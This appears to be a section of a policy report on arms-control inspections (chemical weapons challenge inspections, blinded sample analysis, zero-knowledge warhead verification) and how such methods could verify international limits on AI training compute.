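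From 1988 many countries also ran trials of routine inspections in chemical plants. The American trial took place in 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. These trials generally suggested that inspectors needed to see production records as much as equipment, and that settling the procedure for each plant beforehand saved trouble.

Sampling put secrets at greater risk. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the Senate in 1996 about a trial in which analysts worked out classified details of a rocket propellant from soil and water collected around the plant. A host could cover every machine in such a plant and still reveal the secret through a sample. This is a good argument for tests that look only for listed chemicals.

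The exercises did not persuade everyone that full access was safe. In 1991 the United States retreated from its earlier position and, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a weaker text that let the host decide how far inspectors could go. Under the final compromise, the host can't keep inspectors off the site but negotiates what they see. Trials continued until late in the negotiations. A list of Conference on Disarmament papers includes a Spanish "Report on a trial challenge inspection" dated 5 June 1992, about two months before the Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). In that draft, the Verification Annex takes up more than twice as many pages as the articles of the treaty.

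The British staff were hiding aircraft and electronics from colleagues, and they had good reason to help the exercise succeed. The trials are therefore good evidence that an honest host can protect its secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a dishonest one.

### Routine inspections and facility agreements

Most companies will only ever face routine inspections, which are calmer and involve no accusation against the company. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 and other chemical plants get 120 hours' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

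The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours. According to a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, the briefing covers the plant's activities, its safety rules, and any access restrictions or confidentiality rules. The inspectors then have a right to unimpeded access, within their mandate and any facility agreement, and can ask questions and examine records.

A facility agreement is a contract between the state and the OPCW about inspections at one site. Schedule 2 plants normally have one unless both sides decide they don't need it, while Schedule 3 and other plants have one only if the state asks. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires these agreements to specify which areas inspectors may enter and how much they may do there, how they take and analyse samples, which records and instruments they may use, and where confidential papers stay on the site.

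With such an agreement, the drug company could have settled the argument over its reactor years earlier, with its own engineers and lawyers present and while facing no accusation. The agreement also limits later bargaining. Undeclared sites have no such agreement, but at a declared site that has one, the host may not impede access within the agreement's boundaries during a challenge inspection and can negotiate only access beyond them.

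American companies have further protection under domestic law. A company tells the government team accompanying the inspectors what it considers confidential business information, and the team tries to protect it during the visit. The 1998 law that implements the Convention also exempts this information, with a few exceptions, from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption largely removed a danger that had worried the chemical industry's lawyers a year earlier.

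If a company refuses to let the inspectors in, the US government needs a warrant, a requirement the Senate made a condition of ratification. For a routine visit, an administrative warrant is enough, and a judge can grant one because the site falls under a general inspection scheme. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause. Part X permits this because it lets a host take account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches. Probable cause may be hard to establish, however, because the evidence belongs to the accusing state, which may not want to show it to an American judge.

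### The nuclear version and the American exclusion

Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to stop the spread of knowledge that would help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can tell the agency in advance where it expects to ask for managed access.

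Article 7 lets a company keep some information from the agency, and Article 15, on confidentiality, protects the information the agency does obtain. A centrifuge manufacturer needs both articles. It can cover the rotor, but it can't hide how many rotors it makes if inspectors came to check that number, so it relies on Article 15 to keep the number confidential.

The nuclear rule is harder to apply than the chemical one in one respect. At a chemical plant, the host may hide only what is unrelated to chemical weapons, so the two sides can argue about relevance. At a centrifuge workshop, the most sensitive object is also the most relevant, and the host may still cover it to keep the design from spreading. The agency and the host have to agree on a view that lets inspectors answer their question without seeing the design.

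IAEA hosts also get less time. The Protocol generally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another purpose, whereas a host can take up to five days over an undeclared chemical site.

The United States kept a right to refuse access under its Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009. The protocol excludes any access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with them. President Johnson used the same phrase in his 1967 offer to accept safeguards. American officials decide what the exclusion covers and need not offer the IAEA an alternative when they use it, though they may choose to allow managed access instead.

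This exclusion does little harm to the IAEA's work, because the agency has little to learn from inspecting a nuclear-weapon state. It would do far more damage in an agreement on AI training, which would have to restrain the United States itself.

The 1998 chemical weapons law contains a similar exception that lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. This exception is hard to reconcile with the Convention. Part X lets a host protect national security during an inspection but gives it no right to turn the inspectors away. Even the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site states that the annexes are as binding as the articles. Critics of the exception worried that other members would copy it.

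### Whether a violator could use the same covers

A violator can cover a reactor with a sheet and claim to be protecting commercial secrets, just as an honest company would. The ban on using managed access to conceal a violation doesn't help inspectors much, because they would have to know about the violation to invoke it.

Under managed access, a host that restricts inspection must offer other ways to show compliance, and this duty gives inspectors a better way to tell a violator from an honest company. A violator has to hide the pipes, the drain, the purchase records and the ventilation as well as the reactor, and needs a commercial reason for each. An honest company can usually allow access to most of them, because its secret is in one or two places. Inspectors can also ask for the same fact in several ways, and a host that refuses them all starts to look less like a company protecting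 a catalyst.

A host's refusal of every alternative is evidence of guilt, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose one accused plant in ten is guilty, and that guilty hosts turn down every alternative 80% of the time and innocent ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 accused plants, 8 guilty and 18 innocent ones would turn everything down, so a host that did so would still be more likely innocent than guilty. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. Obstruction justifies more questions and perhaps another inspection, but by itself it doesn't show that the host broke the treaty.

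Delay is probably a bigger danger than covers. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, because it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons there. Iran did not let the agency in until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed extensive demolition and rebuilding, which the agency reported had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Iranian staff then took the samples, under monitoring arrangements agreed with the agency. Critics objected most to letting Iranian staff do this, but samples taken by inspectors would also have come from a building that Iran had already altered.

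Part X limits the delay to days. Five days is enough for a host to drive away a few drums or wipe a computer, but much too short to dismantle a production line and remove every trace from the drains and soil. The accusing state can also watch by satellite for a sudden rush of lorries. Managed access therefore works best against violations that need large equipment or leave residues. When the evidence is a small quantity of material or a file, protection depends mostly on inspectors arriving quickly.

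### A procedure nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there seems to be no public record of a request between then and December 2026. States have had occasions to request one. The United States accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at the US base at Guantánamo Bay. After the Douma attack, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the case for requesting the first such inspection in Syria.

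Sudan is the most recent example. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States told the OPCW's Executive Council that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. Sudan denies the charge. A challenge inspection would have given inspectors a legal right to enter, but states chose to ask Sudan for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the Convention. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, was still waiting in November for sufficiently detailed information. She also appealed to states with evidence to share it.

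Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, presented her remarks as a sign that no evidence existed. Its *Soudan* (2026) adds that Sudan had invited experts to investigate on the ground and that the United States had not replied. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked Sudan to finish its national investigation and share the findings.

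Five European states took the same milder step with Russia in March 2026. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain jointly requested clarification on 5 March and that Russia responded eight days later. France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May.

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The accusing state has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim to be innocent, even if it spent five days cleaning the site. The Executive Council then considers whether the request was an abuse, and can make the accuser pay for the inspection. In Sudan, evidence would be harder to find because of the war and because some of the alleged attacks took place two years ago.

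Defenders of the procedure say that its existence deters violations. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and a threat that nobody has carried out in 29 years has probably lost some of its force. A stronger defence is that states have used other kinds of mission instead. The OPCW lists operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain over the past decade. Germany and Britain wanted help identifying a poison, while Syria let inspectors in under heavy international pressure. These missions gave the OPCW a lot of experience in collecting evidence, but they are weaker evidence of how inspectors would bargain over a covered reactor with a host that wanted them to fail.

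Some members have also not made the practical arrangements that short-notice inspections require. In May 2025, 49 of the 193 members had not arranged the two-year visas that inspectors should have, 51 had not named a point of entry, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. The OPCW limits inspectors' service to seven years, which makes it harder to keep people with the right experience, although it has recently begun to rehire some former inspectors.

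## Instruments that report only the answer

Managed access lets a host cover a reactor, but a few drops from the drain beneath it may still contain the solvent, the product and traces of the catalyst. They will also contain by-products, whose proportions can show how hot the reaction ran or in what order staff added the ingredients. Inspectors only want to know whether a banned chemical is present, but a full analysis of the sample could reveal much of the recipe.

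### What residues revealed in the 1990s

Before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States held seven trial inspections at government and industrial sites. In one, inspectors took soil and water samples outside the buildings of a chemical plant three weeks after a production run. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), the samples revealed the product and details of the process. The passage doesn't name the plant or the chemicals, and the senators who wrote it were critics of the treaty. But the finding is plausible and resembles the result of the rocket-propellant trial that Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described to the same committee.

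Bailey also told the senators that experts at Livermore had tested the equipment inspectors use to analyse samples on site and found that it still contained residue afterwards. If the inspectors took the equipment home, she said, someone could analyse the residue and obtain classified or proprietary information.

Her third warning was about secret sampling, which she said "would be virtually impossible to detect or to prevent". The Wall Street Journal's *Here Come the Spies* (1997), an editorial against the treaty, quoted this and added that an observer in an American mock inspection had obtained proprietary information from soil and water at the edge of the site. Edward O'Malley, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, said at a hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that if he were a foreign spy, he would recruit an inspector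 rather than a company's employee. The treaty would allow the inspector to question the staff, read the records and take samples, he said.

A host can deal with the residue fairly easily by keeping or cleaning the parts that touched the sample. For samples taken openly, the two sides can agree to limit the test. Neither measure helps against an inspector who pockets a handkerchief after wiping a valve with it. The host then has to rely on escorts, protective clothing that stays at the plant, and the inspector's honesty.

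Ronald Lehman, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, accepted at the 1997 hearing that badly conducted inspections could endanger proprietary information. He supported ratification, and complained that opponents of the treaty kept quoting people like him who had raised this risk during the negotiations, without mentioning how the negotiators had dealt with it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, had concluded in 1993 that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

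A company could also lose secrets without any sampling. In August 1991 a mock inspection team visited a Monsanto plant at Luling, Louisiana, with a Monsanto representative assigned to see how much confidential information he could pick up. Just by looking at the equipment, he judged, he had learned enough about one step in making the weedkiller glyphosate to save a competitor considerable time and money. He probably knew better than most visitors what to look for, but a company with a process like this one still needs to cover the equipment as well as limit the chemical tests.

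### Why American samples stay in America

Under the Convention, inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible. If they think it necessary, they may also send samples to outside laboratories that the OPCW has approved, and at least two of these must analyse each sample. The laboratories are in many countries. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's majority noted in 1996 that China and Iran had shown interest in providing laboratories.

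In 1998 Congress wrote the condition on samples set by the U.S. Senate (1997) into the U.S. Code, which forbids sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The plant's owner or manager also decides who takes the sample, which reduces the chance that an inspector will quietly take more than needed.

The United States therefore needed two approved laboratories of its own. It already had one, an Army laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, and in 2000 the State Department chose Livermore as the second. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2001) put the cost of setting it up at $1 million and expected at most one or two samples a month, so cost was a minor objection to the ban.

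The larger problem is credibility. If another country accused the United States of making nerve agents, and the evidence had to leave the site, two laboratories run by or for the American government would analyze it. A correct finding of innocence might still convince nobody who already doubted the government.

The OPCW can partly guard against this by sending each laboratory several unlabelled vials, one of which it has spiked with a known chemical. A laboratory that reports every vial as clean has either missed the chemical or concealed it. This check works better against carelessness than fraud, because a dishonest laboratory could ask the plant what its waste water normally contains and then guess which vial is real.

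Other countries could also copy the ban. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the treaty feared such copying would make the treaty less effective, and that they had hoped to change the provision before Congress passed the law. A government hiding a weapons programme would benefit from having its own chemists do the analysis, and the United States would have little basis for objecting because it has the same ban.

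The ban doesn't protect a company very well either, because the chemists at Livermore can still learn the recipe and the company's main competitor may be American. Limiting what the test can show protects the company from both foreign and American rivals, and American regulations also allow this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples* (2006) restricts analysis during routine inspections to checking that undeclared scheduled chemicals are absent, unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the plant. For challenge inspections, a separate section of *Samples* allows the same limit as Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex.

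### Blinded analysis

A limit of this kind is harder to apply than to write down, because the usual instrument detects nearly everything in the sample. The OPCW leaves the instrument unchanged and restricts what its software displays.

The inspectors bring a gas chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. They first extract the chemicals from the soil or water into a solvent. Some breakdown products of nerve agents don't evaporate easily, so the inspectors treat them with another chemical before the instrument can detect them.

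The chromatograph then vaporises a droplet of the extract, and a stream of helium carries the vapour through a thin coiled tube, typically tens of metres long. The coating inside the tube holds some substances back longer than others, so they come out at different times. As each one emerges, the mass spectrometer uses electrons to break its molecules into charged fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Most substances break up in a characteristic pattern, called a mass spectrum.

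The software, known as AMDIS, separates overlapping patterns and compares each one with a library of known spectra. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote it with chemical weapons inspections in mind. In ordinary use, the screen shows a peak for every substance that came through the tube, and a competent chemist could identify many of them. In blinded mode, the inspector sees only the matches with chemicals in the library. If a sample from the pesticide maker's drain contains 60 substances and none is in the library, she learns only that the software found no listed chemical.

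The library comes from the OPCW Central Analytical Database. Governments and laboratories submit spectra, a group of experts checks them, and the OPCW's Executive Council approves new entries. A host can therefore find out before an inspection which chemicals the software will look for and confirm that its catalyst is not among them.

### False matches and missing chemicals

The library can't contain every banned chemical. Some entries in the Convention's schedules are families of related molecules, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee counted more than 5,000 compounds in one Schedule 1 entry and nearly 24,000 in one Schedule 2 entry. Nobody has made most of them, let alone recorded their spectra. A cheat could choose an obscure member of a family in the hope that the software wouldn't recognise it. This is risky because related nerve agents often break down into the same few acids,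 which the library does contain.

An agent outside the schedules is a worse problem, because a blinded test with a library of scheduled chemicals could report nothing. The nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a group, often called Novichoks, that wasn't on the schedules at the time. Laboratories identified it because Britain wanted them to and didn't limit the analysis in this way. Member states agreed in 2019 to add Novichoks to the schedules, but a blinded test could still miss a new agent that isn't listed.

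The software can also report a listed chemical that isn't there, because similar molecules break into similar fragments. Suppose that a dirty sample contains 100 substances and the library holds 3,000 spectra. The software then makes 300,000 comparisons. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, the chance of at least one false match in the sample is about 26%. Checking the time each substance took to pass through the tube helps a great deal. If only one false match in 50 also has the right time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. (These figures are invented, and real error rates depend on the sample and the settings.)

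The quickest way for a company to disprove a false match is to show the inspectors the data it wanted to hide. It can disclose less by revealing only the peak in question, or by letting the inspectors run a pure sample of the suspected chemical for comparison. If that doesn't resolve the question, the original sample may have to go to a laboratory, where chemists can use other methods.

The software can also miss a listed chemical, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. A large amount of a legitimate product can mask a trace of the chemical, and an inspector who can't see the peaks won't know. She can check by adding a small, known quantity of a listed chemical to a second portion of the sample. If the software misses it, the clean result for the first portion is very little evidence that the chemical is absent.

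### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Engineers call equipment an information barrier if it measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Most work on information barriers concerns nuclear warheads, where the secrets are military.

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle a thousand warheads each. An inspector needs to know that each sealed container holds a real warhead, since a country could hand over fakes and keep its weapons. But a warhead's radiation shows what it is made of and how much material it contains, and a neutron or X-ray image would show its shape. No nuclear-armed country will allow an inspector to record these details. The NPT also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help countries without nuclear weapons make them.

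An early approach was to test an object for a few agreed attributes. The detector and a simple computer sit in a shielded case with no network connection and no permanent memory. The computer checks, for example, whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. A green light means yes and a red light means no. Switching off the power erases the measurements. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000.

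The two sides have to set the thresholds carefully. If they agree on a minimum of 3 kg of plutonium and the light turns green, the inspector learns that the design uses at least 3 kg. If they set the minimum at 500 grams, she learns less, but the host can pass the test with a 500-gram lump of plutonium and keep the warhead.

A stricter test compares the object with a genuine warhead, known as the template. The device measures both and shows a green light only if they match. A lump of plutonium will fail, but the device has to handle a detailed record of a real weapon, so a leak would be much more serious.

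### Whether both sides can trust the device

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector, who distrust each other. The host must check that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must check that its green light is accurate, which they call authentication.

These demands conflict in practice. If the inspectorate builds the device, the host will worry about a hidden transmitter, or a lamp that sends out the measurements in coded flickers too fast to see. If the host builds it, the inspector will worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. She can test the device on harmless objects, but a well-designed switch would only operate when the real container arrived. And once the device has measured a warhead, the host won't let her take it away to open it up.

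Random selection helps guard against a doctored device. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has doctored one device, he succeeds only if she picks it, a 10% chance. If he has doctored two or more, she will take apart at least one of them. The host keeps the device she used, so a hidden recorder would be no use to her.

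Taking a device apart only helps if the inspector can recognise that it has been doctored. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and nobody can check them all. Britain and Norway, which worked together on warhead verification from 2007, kept their jointly designed information barrier simple for this reason. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built one around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope. Chips made decades ago are also easier to trust because their makers are unlikely to have planned for warhead inspections.

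Chemical inspectors face a milder version of the problem. They bring their own instrument, so they have less reason to fear that the host has rigged it. The host mainly needs to make sure that no confidential information leaves with the instrument. The host can inspect it on arrival and keep the data storage when the inspectors leave.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid most of the electronics. Their *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, borrowed an idea from cryptography, Barak's field. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the warhead protocol, the statement is that two objects are the same. Cryptographers have since tried to construct such proofs about AI models.

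The host puts an object between a beam of fast neutrons and an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a shadow picture of the object. The host has to keep this picture secret, so each detector is loaded beforehand with exactly the counts needed to fill in the shadow of a genuine warhead. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with the same total.

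In the following example, the agreed total is 1,000 and there are only three detectors.

| Detector | Preloaded in secret | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 330 | 880 |

The inspector sees only the detectors' totals. For a genuine warhead, all three totals are 1,000, a number she knew before the inspection. For the fake, two of the totals are off by 120.

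Detector counts vary at random. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a difference of 120 is nearly four times the usual variation and very unlikely to be chance. The variation could also reveal the secret. If the host preloaded detector A with exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 counts from the object would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw many measurements could square that variation to estimate the 300. The host therefore has to preload a number that varies at random in the same way as a measured count, so that the total varies by about 32 however much of the 1,000 comes from the object.

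The host could also try to preload the detectors with 580, 300 and 670 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the procedure requires him to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly places one behind the template and the other behind the object presented as a warhead. If he has loaded one set for each, she has a 50% chance of swapping them, and then neither gives the right totals. If he has loaded both sets for the fake, the template fails every time. After five rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of going undetected.

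Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested making secret measurements with bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The host preloads a tube by exposing it to a neutron source, and someone counts the bubbles after the measurement. The tubes have no chips that either side could tamper with. The secret measurement never exists by itself, because the new bubbles form among the preloaded ones and nobody can tell them apart. This largely solves the double trust problem for the detectors, although the host must still keep the preloaded numbers secret and the inspector must be sure that nobody swaps the tubes.

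The method protects the secret only if the objects match. In the example, an inspector who reads 1,120, 1,000 and 880 learns how the fake differs from the genuine warhead. This is arguably fair to a host who cheats, but an honest host could reveal the same information if his staff misaligned a warhead slightly, so he would want to practise the alignment before the inspector arrived.

### From simulation to experiment

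The 2014 article relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a physical test in *Nature Communications*. They used bubble detectors and a source of fast neutrons, but no warhead or nuclear explosive material. They built the test objects from aluminium and steel cubes, which they could rearrange to make matching and non-matching pairs.

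When the object matched the arrangement the detectors were preloaded for, they showed only random variation and no image of the object. When the experimenters changed the arrangement, the detectors showed the difference. The experiment established that real detectors can do what the simulations assumed, at least for simple objects in a laboratory. A warhead is harder to inspect because it emits its own neutrons and may have to stay in its container.

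Fast neutrons reveal shape and density well but are poor at distinguishing isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade uranium with ordinary uranium and still pass. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an experiment to address this problem, in which they fired high-energy photons at stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads. Certain isotopes absorb photons of particular energies and re-emit them, so the signal depends on which isotopes are present. The host hides the amounts by placing a foil containing secret proportions of the same isotopes in the beam's path. The inspector sees only the combined signal and compares it with the one from the template.

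The MIT experiment could tell the stand-ins apart. But this method again needs electronic detectors, which both sides would have to trust. The inspector also sees an actual spectrum, and if she learned what was in the foil, she could work out something about the warhead.

Both methods need a real warhead as the template. If the host supplies a fake template, identical fakes will all match it. The usual proposal is for inspectors to take the template from a missile chosen at random from those on duty, on the reasoning that a country is unlikely to deploy fakes on missiles it relies on. They then have to keep the template under seal, possibly for years, in a store that the host guards. No arms control treaty seems to have used either method so far.

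## What an AI inspector would have to learn, and what can be learned from outside

An information barrier works only if both sides first agree on a short question for it to answer. Warhead inspectors have such a question, but an AI inspector's would depend on the rule being checked, and governments have not yet agreed on any rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, that compliance with many different rules depends on facts about a developer's models, data and code.

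### Four possible rules

| Rule | Fact to check | Secrets it touches |
|---|---|---|
| No training run may exceed a set amount of computation | How many operations the run took | The model's size and the amount of training data |
| Developers must declare every large run | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | How many chips a company has, how well it uses them and what its customers do |
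| A model must pass safety tests before release | How the model scored, and whether it is the one in use | The weights, and the model's abilities and weaknesses |
| Nobody may train on certain data | Whether the training data include it | The data mixture, and personal or licensed material |

An inspector who checks the first rule by calculating the total number of training operations learns both the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the chips work out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³, operations.

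The inspector could count chips and hours instead. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 24 days for this run. From the total number of operations alone, she can't distinguish the model from one twice as large trained on half as much data. But to calculate that total, she has to know how many useful operations each chip does a second (here about 40% of its top speed), and companies compete over that figure too.

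To check the second rule, the inspectorate has to show that something did not happen, so it must account for nearly all the computing time on every large group of chips, including time rented to customers or spent on failed experiments. A competitor with those records could guess when the company will release its next model.

A safety test requires running the model, so the weights and the test must be on the same machine. The company might submit a safer model than the one it sells. The inspectorate also has to keep its questions secret, because a company that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. If the test is about weapons, the model's answers may be too dangerous for inspectors to read.

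The fourth rule could cover biological sequence data, an example from Baker and colleagues. A program could search the training data for listed items and report only the matches, much as the OPCW's blinded software does with chemicals. The company could still disguise those items or leave them out of the copy it submits. Small amounts are especially hard to rule out. Baker and colleagues expect their methods to support a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a company could add a few documents with very little computation.

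### Large weights and small recipes

If the inspectorate uses equipment that holds weights and methods, the host can limit how fast information leaves that equipment. This protects weights far better than methods, because weights take up much more space. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a 10-kilobyte training recipe takes up 80,000.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy a trillion weights | Time to copy the recipe |
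|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits a second | 185 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 1,000 bits a second | 507 years | 80 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | 507,000 years | 22 hours |

A thief could steal a model faster than the middle column shows. Rounding each weight to 4 bits usually reduces a model's quality only slightly, and it cuts the time by three-quarters. Many useful models are also much smaller. One with 20 billion weights, at 4 bits each, would take 22 hours to send over the fastest of these links. A cautious host would therefore set the limit well below a million bits a second.

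No practical limit on the speed of outgoing messages protects a recipe, because the valuable part may be a single sentence. The host has to control what the messages contain as well as their length. If the two sides agree that 20 tests will each produce a pass or a fail, the results reveal at most 20 bits. Baker and colleagues add that a company that knows which tests the inspectorate will run can predict some of the results and check the outgoing message against them. But even one bit can reveal a method if a test checks whether the company uses a particular technique.

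The limit also applies only to the inspectorate's equipment. A data centre that serves customers normally sends out far more than a million bits a second, and the company has to guard its weights there whether or not inspectors come.

### What a rival would gain

There is little public evidence of what these secrets are worth, and most of it concerns methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development.) The transformer architecture, which most current language models use, cut the computation by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years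 of progress at that rate.

On that trend, a rival that stole a full year's improvements could train a $300 million model for about $100 million, if computation were its only cost. A real leak would probably be worth much less, because the estimate includes published methods, such as the transformer, as well as secret ones. Companies also discover the same methods independently.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for weights. A rough guide is the rival's cost of training a similar model, which falls by two-thirds a year on the same trend. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that if American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Stolen American weights would save that company some months of work and then go out of date. They would be worth far more to a government or criminal group that could not train such a model. A stolen method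 can stay useful longer, because the thief can apply it to every later model.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Most proposals for AI inspections follow the IAEA in counting something physical that the forbidden activity needs. Baker and colleagues chose computation because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track. The chips that do the computation are fairly well suited to counting. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could therefore follow chips from the factory onwards.

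Inspectors could also account for computation as the IAEA accounts for uranium. They would multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, then subtract the declared work to find what is unexplained. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can measure use to within 5%, an operator could hide 360,000 of those hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 5 × 10²³ operations, or half the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose for an entire training run. The amount an operator could hide grows with the size of the site, as it does at enrichment plants. With 100,000 chips, the same 5% would be five times the limit every month.

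An operator can also understate what his chips can do, just as operators of enrichment plants can understate their plants' capacity. If he declares that a job took 100 hours when good software finishes it in 70, he has 30 hours left for other work. Baker and colleagues would treat unnecessarily slow work as a warning sign, but to recognise it inspectors have to know how fast good software runs, and that may be a commercial secret.

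The analogy fails in other places. Swipe samples can reveal forbidden enrichment long afterwards, but a chip looks the same after running a forbidden job, so an annual count of chips reveals almost nothing about how they were used. Copying a model's weights removes nothing, so an inventory wouldn't show the theft. Limits for AI would also need updating much more often. The IAEA can keep the same figure for how much material one bomb needs, but if training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to prevent training of an equally capable model.

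### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectorate's job into four subgoals. It has to verify that:

- the developer really did the work it declared (1A);
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules (1B);
- known data centres did no other large piece of work (2A);
- there are no unknown data centres, or large scattered groups of chips, that somebody could use for a violation (2B).

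A sensible cheat will choose the subgoal under which inspectors are least likely to catch him. If they would catch 90% of violations under three subgoals and 20% under the fourth, their chance of catching him is 20%.

The paper then describes six layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four subgoals alone, with the others as backup. The layers differ greatly in what the host would have to expose.

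| Layer | How it works | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Code, data and possibly weights, if the security fails |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Pieces of the model and its data, unless the tap keeps them sealed |
| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use, heat or radio emissions | The timing and type of work, and perhaps the model's architecture |
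| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the inspectorate | Whatever an employee chooses to report |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Whatever staff let slip, within the agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Anything the spies can get |

Sensors reveal relatively little, but they can't check everything. They help inspectors find undeclared work in a known data centre. To check that the declared work is genuine, Baker and colleagues propose also rerunning parts of it on separate computers, which need the code and data. A power meter also can't show what a model is able to do or which documents it was trained on. Inspectors can therefore do much of the checking for a limit on computation or a ban on undeclared runs from outside, but safety tests and bans on using certain data require some access to the model or its data.

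Most of the technical layers are a long way from use. Baker and colleagues found plausible designs for all of them but expect operators to be able to bypass them until they have been developed and tested much further. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also noted that rules in Europe and the United States had relied on companies' own figures for computation, with no independent technical check.

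### Counting chips and watching cables

Counting chips needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres, partly because many smaller sites may be able to train one model together. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

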